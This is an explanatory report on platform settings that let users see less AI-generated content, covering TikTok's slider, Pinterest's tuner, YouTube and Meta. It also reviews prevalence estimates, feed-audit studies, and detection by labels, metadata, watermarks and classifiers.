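# User controls for filtering AI-generated content, and the power of defaults

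## What does it take for a filter to change what people see?

AI-generated content, also called synthetic content, here means images, video, audio or text made wholly or mostly by a generative model. User controls for it are settings that let a person ask a platform to show less of it. The Japanese art-sharing site pixiv (2022) announced one for its searches after a surge of inquiries about AI artwork, and TikTok has had one for its main video feed since November 2025. These settings are usually off until a person turns them on, and their effect then depends a good deal on the platform's ranking system.

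### How a filter acts on a feed

A feed is the stream of items that a platform's ranking system chooses for a user. In simplified form, the system works in rounds. It collects candidate items, some from accounts the user follows and many from strangers. A model then estimates how likely the user is to watch each item to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. The platform weights these estimates, adds them into a single score, and shows the highest-scoring items first. The user's behaviour then feeds into the next round of estimates. Some of it is explicit signals, which the user sends on purpose, such as pressing "Not interested". The rest is implicit signals, such as watch time, which accumulate whether or not the user intends to send them.

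A platform can label an AI-generated item, remove it, or filter it. A label tells viewers that the item is AI-generated but doesn't change its score, so the item may appear as often as before. Removal takes the item away from everyone. A filter changes the list only for people who have it on, either by dropping the item or by lowering its score so that other candidates rank above it. Lowering the score is a form of demotion, which means showing an item to fewer people without removing it.

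Labelling, bans and demotion are all in use. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 18 had rules on disclosing or labelling AI-generated content. Stack Overflow banned it from answers, and Yelp banned it from reviews. Medium allowed fully AI-generated articles but kept them out of its recommendations. Demotion does not need the platform's cooperation. Scientific American described a browser extension, built for a study in *Science*, that uses a language model to move polarising posts up or down in a user's X feed without deleting any. Software from an outside party that filters or ranks content on the user's behalf is called middleware.

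### What counts as AI-generated

Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 platforms explicitly define AI-generated content or a related term, and their definitions differ. TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio "generated or modified by deep- or machine-learning processes", with no minimum amount of AI. pixiv counts only work in which AI carries out "all or most of the production process".

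Read literally, TikTok's wording covers a holiday clip with a replaced sky and an interview with machine-cleaned sound, as well as a fully generated talking cat. It does not mention text, so an AI-written script that a person reads to camera would not count. pixiv's wording excludes the holiday clip and the interview, and would also exclude an illustration whose artist drew the figures by hand and generated a small part of the background. But it does cover text, so a story generated from a prompt and posted with little editing counts just as a picture would.

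Someone who is tired of fake animals probably does not want to lose the holiday clips. A painter who wants to see only handmade work may want the generated background gone too. The definition also determines what counts as a mistake. Hiding the retouched clip is correct under TikTok's wording, but under pixiv's it is a false positive, meaning a human-made item wrongly marked as AI-generated.

A platform also sometimes uses more than one definition. TikTok's *Misleading and false content*, a page of rules for advertisers, sets its threshold at changes beyond minor tweaks. TikTok's automatic label for ordinary videos applies to those "completely generated or significantly edited with AI", according to the guidelines compared in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025). YouTube's disclosure rule, as Gao and colleagues quote it, covers realistic scenes and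 exempts clearly unrealistic or animated content, which includes most AI cartoons. A filter that relies on labels will miss whatever the labelling rule leaves out, however broad the official definition is.

Splitting "AI-generated" into narrower categories helps a little. The questionnaire in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) separated fully AI-generated posts from posts in which AI had added, replaced or removed parts of existing material. This report's definition, "wholly or mostly" AI-generated, is close to pixiv's and has the same weakness. Judging whether an item is "mostly" AI-generated depends on how it was made, which the finished item often does not show.

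Several of the available counts cover only "slop", a still narrower category. In *AI-Generated "Slop" in Online Biomedical Science Educational Videos*, Jones, Newman and colleagues (2025) noted that the word has no single accepted definition and proposed defining it as material made mostly or entirely by generative AI, with little or no apparent human care for its accuracy or usefulness. By that definition, a carefully checked AI animation is synthetic but not slop.

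### How common it is

The number that matters for a filter is exposure, the share of the items a person sees that are AI-generated. Platforms have the records needed to measure it, but outsiders mostly do not. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies have closed or restricted the tools that researchers need to draw representative samples. The paper's own random samples show why a count of uploads is a poor substitute for exposure. A YouTube video with 150 views ranks in the 68th percentile, so about two thirds of the videos on the site have fewer views than that. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, but hardly anyone may have watched most of them.

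Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, tried to measure exposure more directly. In May 2026 it opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and judged them by hand. It classed 294 of them, or 59 percent, as slop, which it defined as videos with obviously AI-generated visuals and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. A subheading in the same report gives the figure as "one in three", which does not match Kapwing's own count. Because TikTok has no history for a new account, it shows popular videos for a broad audience, adjusted for location and language.

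Still, all 500 videos came from one account. If they had been independent draws, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, but they were not, because the feed adjusts as the user scrolls. A reviewer who lingers over a doubtful clip to judge it may be shown more like it. Reviewers judging by eye also tend to miss the most convincing fakes. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* points out that Kapwing, which sells video tools, stands to gain commercially from this kind of comparison.

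Kapwing counted 104 slop videos among the first 500 Shorts on a new YouTube account, or 21 percent. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, in The Next Web, presents this count and the TikTok one as a single study, but the YouTube figure seems to come from an earlier Kapwing report, which Search Engine Journal had covered in March. The popular claim that TikTok has three times as much slop therefore compares different months as well as different sites. Kapwing also did not compare a feed with TikTok's control on against a feed with it off, so The Next Web's conclusion that TikTok's controls had not meaningfully reduced the slop reaching new users does not follow from the 59 percent found there.

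New York Times journalists got a higher figure for YouTube from a different starting point. Their account in The Star, *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), describes a 15-minute session of recommended Shorts that began after a CoComelon nursery song. More than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This was one session from several weeks of testing.

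The best independent estimate for a video platform is probably that of Stanusch and colleagues at the non-profit AI Forensics. In June 2025 they searched for 13 hashtags, among them #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland, and annotators fluent in the local languages labelled the top 30 results by hand. Roughly 25 percent of the TikTok results contained synthetic imagery. Accounts that specialise in automated production had posted more than 80 percent of that material. On Instagram the team found only 13 such posts. They chose search over feeds because a feed depends too heavily on its owner's viewing history to represent the whole platform. The 25 percent is therefore not a measure of exposure in feeds, which could be higher or lower. It also includes partly synthetic items, and it is almost a year older than Kapwing's count.

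Two companies that sell AI detectors have estimated how much of what people see in their feeds is AI-generated. Pangram analysed roughly a million posts that consenting users of its browser extension had scrolled past on LinkedIn, Medium, X, Reddit and Substack, according to 404 Media. The Decoder puts the AI share of long LinkedIn posts at 41 percent. An average over the five sites means little because it depends on how much LinkedIn the volunteers happened to read. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items but 62 percent of the flagged ones, according to PPC Land, so its items were flagged about three times as often as those from the other four sites combined. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports a similar exercise by GPTZero, whose detector flagged over 18 percent of 43 million posts since mid-July, and 42 percent on LinkedIn. Both samples are large, but they come from people who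 chose to install an AI detector, and each company used its own product to classify the posts.

The figures vary widely by subject. On TikTok's tag pages, Kapwing found 57.4 percent slop in the Kids category and 1.3 percent in Fashion. Jones and colleagues searched YouTube and TikTok for biochemistry and cell biology in early 2025 and classed 5.3 percent of the videos (57 of 1,082) as slop. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) has the advantage of a sample weighted by views, from October 2025, but it covers only false or misleading posts on public affairs. Of those posts, 24 percent on TikTok and 19 percent on YouTube were AI-generated. Such posts made up about a quarter of what people viewed in the TikTok sample, so the AI-generated ones made up roughly 6 percent, not counting accurate AI-generated posts.

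Exposure varies so much that a single figure for a platform would mislead. A toddler's feed and a fashion student's may have almost nothing in common. Better numbers may come from *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, a UMass Amherst project in which Ye, Mehta and colleagues compare creators' tags, TikTok's labels and an independent detector on a random sample of videos. A Rutgers study instead records posts in the feeds of consenting participants on X and LinkedIn, according to the Chrome Web Store page for *Social AI Feed Detector*.

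### Uptake, recall and the feed's response

How many people have a filter on depends partly on its default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing. An opt-in filter is off until the user turns it on, as parental controls on a tablet usually are. Kapwing cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which 51 percent of parents used these tablet controls. An opt-out filter is on until the user turns it off, as email spam filters normally are. Under active choice, nothing is preselected and the user has to pick, just as some card terminals won't finish a sale until the customer presses yes or no to a receipt.

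Any of these designs can lower exposure only if people have the filter on, the filter recognises AI-generated items, and the feed then shows less of what it recognises. The first condition depends on uptake, the share of users who turn on an available control, if the filter is opt-in, and on the share who leave it on if it is opt-out. The share of AI-generated items the filter recognises is its recall. The third condition is easy to overlook, because the ranking system can treat a user's filter setting as one weak signal among hundreds.

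A filter's overall effect is the product of three shares: the share of users who turn it on, the share of AI-generated items it recognises, and the share of recognised items the feed withholds. If each share is half, the number of AI-generated items reaching users falls by one eighth. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so if 5 percent of users have the filter on, even perfect detection and a feed that withholds everything flagged will remove only 5 percent of the AI-generated items that all users would have seen. For someone who has turned the filter on, only the other two shares matter, so a filter can work well for its users while having almost no effect on what everyone else sees.

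The simple product assumes that people who turn the filter on would otherwise have seen about as much AI-generated content as people who don't, but they might have seen more or less. It also leaves out the items that the ranking system puts in place of the filtered ones. Some of these will be AI-generated items that the filter failed to recognise, so a full calculation would show a somewhat smaller drop in exposure.

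## Which controls do platforms offer, and does the feed obey them?

Platforms differ in how much control they give users over AI-generated content. pixiv lets users hide AI-generated work from search results. TikTok and Pinterest only offer to recommend less of it, and their ranking systems determine how much less. YouTube labels AI-generated content but has no filter for it, and Meta's controls are for topics in general.

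### TikTok's slider

TikTok's control is a slider in Manage Topics, a settings page that Social Media Today dates to June 2025. Make Tech Easier's *Reduce AI Content in Your TikTok Feed Using the New Slider Tool* gives a six-tap path to it: the profile page, the menu in the top right corner, "Settings & privacy", "Content & display", "Content preferences" and "Manage topics". According to TechSpot, the page already had sliders for eleven other subjects, including dance, pets, humour and travel, and each has five levels.

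TikTok announced in November 2025 that it would begin testing the AI slider within weeks (*More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content*, 2025). TikTok (2026) published a nearly identical text for sub-Saharan Africa in March, so the control probably did not reach every region at the same time.

TikTok says the setting is meant to help people "tailor the diverse range of content in their feed", not to remove or replace content entirely. Even the lowest of the five levels therefore only demotes AI-generated content, and the announcement gives no figure for how much less of it a user should expect at that level. The announcement also mentions only the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. Someone who searches for a hashtag may see as much AI-generated content as before, and Stanusch and colleagues found their 25 percent in search results.

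The slider works upwards too. TikTok's own example is a person who loves AI-generated history videos and would like more of them.

AI-generated content is an odd entry in a list of subjects because it is a way of making videos, and a video made that way also has a subject. A generated clip of a cat baking bread, for example, also belongs under pets, food and humour. If a user turns pets up and AI-generated content down, the ranking system gets conflicting instructions about that clip, and the announcement does not specify which takes priority. Gao and colleagues noted that feed controls typically deal with topics, and they recommended similar controls for production methods.

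TikTok has other tools that might help users avoid AI-generated videos. Keyword filters screen out videos by words the user enters, so they catch AI-generated videos only when the creator has described them that way. A refresh resets the whole feed. The "Not interested" button, which appears after a long press on the screen, rejects one video at a time. *Control your scroll*, a leaflet from the New Zealand online-safety organisation Netsafe, says that after a user presses this button, similar videos, topics or trends "won't be recommended to you".

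Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that TikTok also launched a page in November 2026 where anyone can upload an image or video to check whether TikTok's own AI tools made or edited it. The page looks for TikTok's watermark. It can resolve doubt about a single clip, but it doesn't change the feed.

### Pinterest, pixiv and the survey of 40 platforms

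Pinterest, a site where people collect images called Pins, launched its tuner in October 2025. A user opens the page for refining recommendations, finds a tab for generative AI, and switches off each category where they want to see less AI. The first categories were ones where AI images are common, such as beauty, art, fashion and home decor. The tuner applies only to "eligible image Pins", so it doesn't affect videos.

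Before the launch, Pinterest described the choice as a signal to its systems to recommend less of this type of content, in a text that Gao and colleagues quote. So the tuner, like TikTok's slider, demotes AI-generated content. Since November 2026, parents can also use a new page of parental controls to reduce the AI-generated content in a teenager's recommendations (Abdullahi, 2026, *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*). A parent who never sees that feed has little chance of noticing whether the setting works.

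pixiv's setting is simpler. Its help page, as Gao and colleagues quote it, promises three options for AI-generated work in search results but names only two, "Display" and "Hide". The paper describes this as removing AI-generated work from a user's feed, though the quoted text covers only search.

A "Hide" setting is also easier to check than a slider. If someone chooses it and a search still shows a picture its artist marked as AI-generated, the filter has failed. Under "see fewer", no single picture shows a failure, because the platform never promised to hide any particular picture.

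Medium keeps fully AI-generated articles out of its recommendations. If one appears anyway, Medium tells readers to press "Show less" in the menu beside the story, which removes it and is supposed to retrain the algorithm. Medium says readers don't need to report the story.

Gao and colleagues surveyed 40 platforms and found only four with tools for adjusting the amount of AI-generated content: DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and pixiv. They collected the platforms' pages between April and June 2025, several months before TikTok announced its slider, which would bring the count to five. Pinterest's tuner had not launched by then either, and the passage they cite describes an experiment that the company planned to run "soon". Other platforms may have added controls since, and the method could miss controls that a platform did not describe on a public page.

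### YouTube and Meta in late 2026

YouTube labels AI-generated videos but has no setting that filters videos by these labels. Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, confirmed in November that viewers could not block such videos from their searches or recommendations. The label appears over the video on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, and below the player on longer ones. These labels appear on photorealistic material and videos with substantial AI changes. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered material, viewers have to open the full description to find the disclosure.

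The workarounds Oisin suggests are blunt. Turning off Shorts also removes the human-made ones. Paying for YouTube Premium removes all adverts, including AI-generated ones, but does not filter the videos. A browser extension can filter more selectively, but only in the browser. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube was also testing surveys in which viewers flag slop. Viewers can use these surveys to tell YouTube what they think of a video, but not to set a filter.

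Meta's Your Algorithm control on Instagram lets users see a summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and ask for more or less of any topic. Users open it by tapping an icon in the corner of the Reels or Explore page. Since June 2026, each request has applied across the main feed, Reels and Explore, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*. It is unclear whether a request for less AI-generated content would work, because the control is built around topics.

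Instagram also has a "Not Interested" option on individual posts. When someone selects it, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, the system "will attempt to filter out similar content in the future", which is a weaker promise than the one in the TikTok leaflet.

On YouTube, and probably on Instagram, a person who wants less AI-generated content has to reject it one item at a time. Researchers have tested this kind of feedback quite thoroughly, but never on AI-generated content specifically.

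### Asking TikTok for less

The most careful test is in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It compared pressing "Not interested", an explicit signal, with skipping a video, an implicit one, but did not test the AI slider. It covered three topics: cooking videos, which are common and mostly harmless; fitness videos, which are common and sometimes harmful; and sports betting videos, which are rarer and can encourage gambling.

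Two people's feeds are hard to compare because their viewing histories differ, so the team cloned accounts. It ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched. It then altered those messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. This gave both accounts the same viewing history on TikTok's servers, although nobody had watched anything on the second.

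To check that this worked, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and fetched the next 200 recommendations for each without sending any new signals. The clones' feeds had about as much cooking as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three fresh accounts.

The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched the first 25 results, and then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The feed adapted quickly, and cooking videos made up 44.5 percent of it, compared with 8.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. The shares were 44.5 and 1.5 percent for sports betting, and 38 and 1.5 percent for fitness.

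In the second phase, the researchers cloned the account four times. Two clones skipped every video. The other two watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one "Not interested". Watching a video normally counts as interest, so this second pair sent mixed signals, which if anything should make the button look weaker than it is.

The clearest figures come from a separate test on cooking alone, with two accounts for each behaviour and 400 videos per pair. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed "Not interested". Accounts that skipped therefore saw about half as much cooking as those that watched. Accounts that pressed "Not interested" saw 84 percent less, which was not significantly different from a feed with no personalisation.

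The 84 percent figure overstates the button's effect a little, because people who dislike cooking videos do not usually watch them to the end. Skipping may be a fairer comparison, and the button removed about 70 percent of the cooking videos that remained after skipping, which is still a large effect.

The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. Both kinds of signal reduced the topic's share over time. "Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs: three for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

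In the third phase, one account in each pair kept rejecting the topic, while the other went back to watching it. The researchers counted the run as a relapse if the second account then got significantly more videos on the topic than the first.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
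| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The button's effect lasted better, but renewed watching could still override it, so the leaflet's promise that similar videos "won't be recommended" is only partly true. A run without a relapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because each comparison used only 200 videos per account. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 videos on it, the other had to see about 25 before the difference became statistically significant, so smaller relapses would not have counted.

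The experiment does not show whether the effect of rejecting a topic wears off by itself, because every account that stopped rejecting the topic also began watching it again. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* therefore went slightly too far in summing up the result as an effect that fades unless the user keeps repeating the feedback.

Users may want a feed to bring back a topic they had turned down. Someone who was tired of recipes in March and watches them eagerly in June has probably changed their mind. Watch time is weaker evidence of interest in AI-generated content, because people may also linger on a clip when they are unsure whether it is real. Someone who has set the slider to its lowest level could therefore get more AI-generated videos by pausing to check whether videos are real.

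Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Their accounts did not like, share or comment on anything, followed nobody, and never took up a new interest to replace the old one. The accounts also rejected a single topic more consistently than most people would. The experiment tested TikTok's system at only one point in time. The researchers accept that a statistically significant drop can still disappoint real users, many of whom complain that the button does nothing.

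### Why two YouTube audits disagreed

That complaint predates TikTok's slider, and two audits of YouTube's feedback buttons have results on it that seem at first to conflict. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, covered 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a deletion from the watch history. In a control group, it sent nothing.

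The researchers then counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of these recommendations, deleting videos from the watch history prevented 29 percent, disliking them prevented 12 percent, and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts to test ways of removing a topic from YouTube's recommendations. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single method to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

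The gap between 11 and 88 percent probably has several causes. The automated accounts had short histories that were mostly about one topic, and every press rejected the same kind of video. The volunteers had used YouTube for years, rejected many kinds of videos for many reasons, and kept watching whatever else they liked. A single press from a volunteer might mean that they disliked the subject, disliked the presenter or had already seen the video.

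The two teams also measured different things. Ricks and McCrosky looked for recommendations similar to particular rejected videos, while Liu and colleagues measured one topic's share of the homepage. That may explain why blocking the channel worked best in the Mozilla study. Blocking stops the most obvious repeats, which come from the same channel, but it is a slow way to remove a topic that thousands of channels cover. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, so even their own result depends on which recommendations are measured. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two studies.

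YouTube replied to Mozilla that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. If so, a low figure is partly a design choice. The echo-chamber argument makes some sense for political opinions, but it is harder to apply to AI-generated content, which a person can avoid without avoiding any subject or opinion.

The TikTok audit fits this pattern. Its 84 percent is close to the 88 percent that Liu and colleagues found, and it also comes from automated accounts that persistently pressed the same button about one topic. Both results show that a ranking system can respond strongly to explicit feedback. Mozilla's result is probably closer to what an ordinary user gets from pressing the button occasionally.

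Blocking accounts may work better against AI-generated content than against most topics. Most of the synthetic material that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok came from specialised accounts, so each block would remove a source that posts little else. New accounts are easy to open, though, so the user would have to keep blocking.

### Controls that satisfy without working

Users are poorly placed to judge whether these controls work. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, built an experimental social media feed with some settings that worked and others that behaved at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings did anything. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random.

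The researchers also asked how people manage their real feeds. Use of the existing controls had little connection with satisfaction, and people often fell back on improvised methods such as scrolling quickly past unwanted content. So offering a control does not by itself satisfy everyone. The placebo effect may depend on how visible the setting is, since people can easily forget one that is six taps deep.

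Users can also underestimate a control that works. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44 percent had not known that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew of it rated its effectiveness at only 3.42 out of 5, although it removed 88 percent of a topic in the same paper's experiment.

TikTok's slider is especially hard for users to judge. Suppose a quarter of someone's feed is AI-generated. A session of 20 videos will contain five AI-generated ones on average, but the number will usually vary between two and eight by chance. If the slider cuts the share to a fifth of the feed, the average drops to four, and nobody would notice. Users would also have to recognise which videos are AI-generated. Satisfaction surveys, user reviews and complaints are therefore poor evidence of whether an AI filter works.

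### The test that would settle it

There seems to be no independent test of TikTok's slider or Pinterest's tuner. The cloning method would suit the slider well. Researchers could build an account that watches an ordinary mix of videos, some of them AI-generated, then clone it several times and set the clones' sliders to the lowest, middle and highest levels. All the clones would have to scroll at the same time, from the same country, and treat every video alike, since any difference in watch time would itself change the feed. Reviewers who did not know which clone a video came from would judge whether it was AI-generated, and the researchers would note whether TikTok had labelled it.

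Labels help distinguish two ways the slider can fail. If labelled AI-generated videos become rare at the lowest level but unlabelled ones stay as common, the feed is following the setting, but TikTok is failing to detect some AI-generated videos. If labelled videos hardly decline, the ranking system is giving the setting little weight, and better detection would not help much.

Suppose again that a quarter of the feed is AI-generated at the middle level. At the 99 percent confidence level that Kaplan and colleagues used, the test would need about 220 videos per setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall by half, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 20 percent. Both figures treat the videos as independent draws, so the real requirement is higher, and several clones at each level would be better than one that scrolls for a long time.

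A second phase could use the relapse design. Half of the clones with the slider at its lowest level would start watching AI-generated videos to the end, without changing the setting. If their feeds filled with AI-generated videos again, the ranking system would be treating the slider setting as just one signal among several, which watch time can outweigh.

Pinterest's tuner allows a simpler comparison because it works by category. A researcher could switch off AI-generated Pins for home decor, leave them on for art, and compare the two categories within one account before and after the change. The comparison would be slightly off if turning down AI-generated Pins in one category also affected the other.

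Tests with automated accounts would still not show what ordinary people see in their feeds, and the YouTube audits differed on that point. To find out, researchers could recruit volunteers who let them record their feeds, ask a random half to turn the slider down, and compare the two groups over several weeks. TikTok could make the same comparison for far more people using its own records, and it may already have the results because it introduced the slider as a test.

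## How much AI-generated content can a filter recognise?

A feed can hold back only the items that its platform has recognised as AI-generated, even if it follows every setting perfectly. Platforms recognise these items in four ways: disclosure by creators, metadata attached to the file, invisible watermarks in the picture or sound, and classifiers trained to tell AI-generated material from human work. The large platforms combine several of these methods, and each one misses different items.

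### Disclosure by creators

The simplest way to identify AI-generated content is to have creators tick a box when they upload it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. All four let creators label their own posts. TikTok and YouTube require a label on realistic AI-generated material. Instagram requires one on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not on still images, and X has no such requirement.

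Creators have reasons not to disclose AI-generated content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which engagement fell for posts with AI labels. Filters add another reason, because a creator who discloses loses viewers who have the filter on, whom an undisclosed video might still reach. YouTube promises in *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* that disclosure won't limit a video's audience or earnings, and warns that it may add a permanent label if a creator fails to disclose.

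Even companies with a reputation to protect often don't disclose their use of AI. The software-review site Capterra surveyed more than 1,600 marketers for *Should Marketers Label AI-Generated Content on Social Media?* The average company used generative AI for 39 percent of its social media content, and fewer than a third of companies consistently labelled that content.

Until recently, platforms relied almost entirely on creators to label AI-generated content. Only about half of the AI-generated TikTok videos that Stanusch and colleagues found in June 2025 carried any disclosure, and creators had applied all but one of the labels. In a collection of 10,722 posts from four platforms, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that by August 2026 creators had applied only 37 percent of the AI labels on TikTok and 42 percent of those on Instagram.

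Instagram is also testing a voluntary AI creator tag for whole accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. A filter that relied on this tag would also hide any human-made posts from tagged accounts.

### Metadata

The main metadata standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each file. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the manifest is a set of signed statements about where the file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. The signature lets a platform check whether anyone has changed the statements since they were signed.

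The manifest is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without one, and most platforms discard the manifest on upload. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test in which reporters posted a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora, with its manifest intact, to eight platforms. All eight stripped the manifest, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

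A platform that strips a clip's manifest can still filter the clip, since it can read the manifest first. The loss matters when someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts and found that platforms were still removing most of the original metadata. Only TikTok consistently added a new signal to files it had labelled.

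A missing manifest is weak evidence of how an item was made. *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper on watermarks, points out that a platform could deter people from removing manifests only by treating their absence as suspicious, and that this would require provenance data on human-made files too. Most people's photos don't have it, so a filter that followed this rule today would hide many of them.

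Platforms can also miss metadata that survives. The IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, traced several failures to incompatible formats. Meta's generator put its AI tag in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in C2PA manifests. Instagram appeared to read only the first format and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used.

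### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. Because it is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) rates watermarks as more durable than C2PA metadata and suggests using them to recover that metadata when it is lost.

The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025) report in *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!* that Google's Gemini chatbot recognised the watermark in ten slightly edited screenshots of Gemini images. It failed on another image that a student had cropped heavily and covered with random distortions. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) also saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen.

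A watermark identifies only the output of tools that add it. The SynthID watermark used to cover only Google's tools, but OpenAI adopted it in 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found it in an image from the generator Runway. Meta has a separate watermark called Content Seal. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) reports that only TikTok can read TikTok's watermark. TikTok adds it to videos from its own AI tools and to uploads with C2PA metadata, which should help it recognise those videos if someone downloads and reposts them.

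A platform would need a working detector for each maker's watermark to check them all. In August 2026, as new laws in California and the European Union began to require detection tools, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

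### Classifiers

A classifier can work without the cooperation of the generator's developer. Its own developers train it on examples of human and AI-generated work, and it then gives each new item a score. The platform sets a threshold and treats items that score above it as AI-generated. A lower threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives.

Classifiers often struggle with generators that were not in their training data. Notebookcheck, a technology site, gave this as the reason images from Google's then new Nano Banana Pro could go undetected. In its easiest test, it converted an image to another format and removed the metadata but left the visible Gemini watermark. Two of the six detectors still failed. Text classifiers have a similar weakness. The Reuters Institute describes Pangram, one of the most accurate, as vulnerable to new models, attempts to "humanise" AI-generated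 text and natural changes in how people write.

The music service Deezer (2026) reports much better results. It says its detector is 99.8 percent accurate, meaning that it misses about two AI-generated tracks in a thousand. This is the company's own estimate of recall, and it gives no separate false positive rate. The detector is meant for fully AI-generated tracks, especially from popular generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it can extend the detector to almost any other generator given suitable examples, and that it has made progress on detecting AI-generated music without them.

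Images that circulate online are harder to recognise. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that had appeared as evidence for claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors tested did worse on this collection than their own average on eight other benchmarks. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors in the study answered "real", so a majority vote among several detectors would not catch them. The collection probably overstates the problem for an ordinary feed, because a fake that passes as news is likely to be more convincing than an AI image made for entertainment.

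YouTube began detecting AI-generated content automatically in May 2026. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), the platform adds a label if its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not said whether they used AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of labelled videos rose sharply among those uploaded from July 2026 onwards. Better detection may explain the rise, but so might an increase in AI-generated uploads.

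### What labelling audits found

Auditors can estimate recall by posting items they know to be AI-generated and counting how many get labelled. Indicator published the first large audit of this kind in October 2025. Over three weeks, it put up 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

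Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test in September 2026 with 17 files from ten generators. Using standard settings, they posted each file wherever the platform and format allowed, for a total of 59 uploads. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of them, or 61 percent.

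| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

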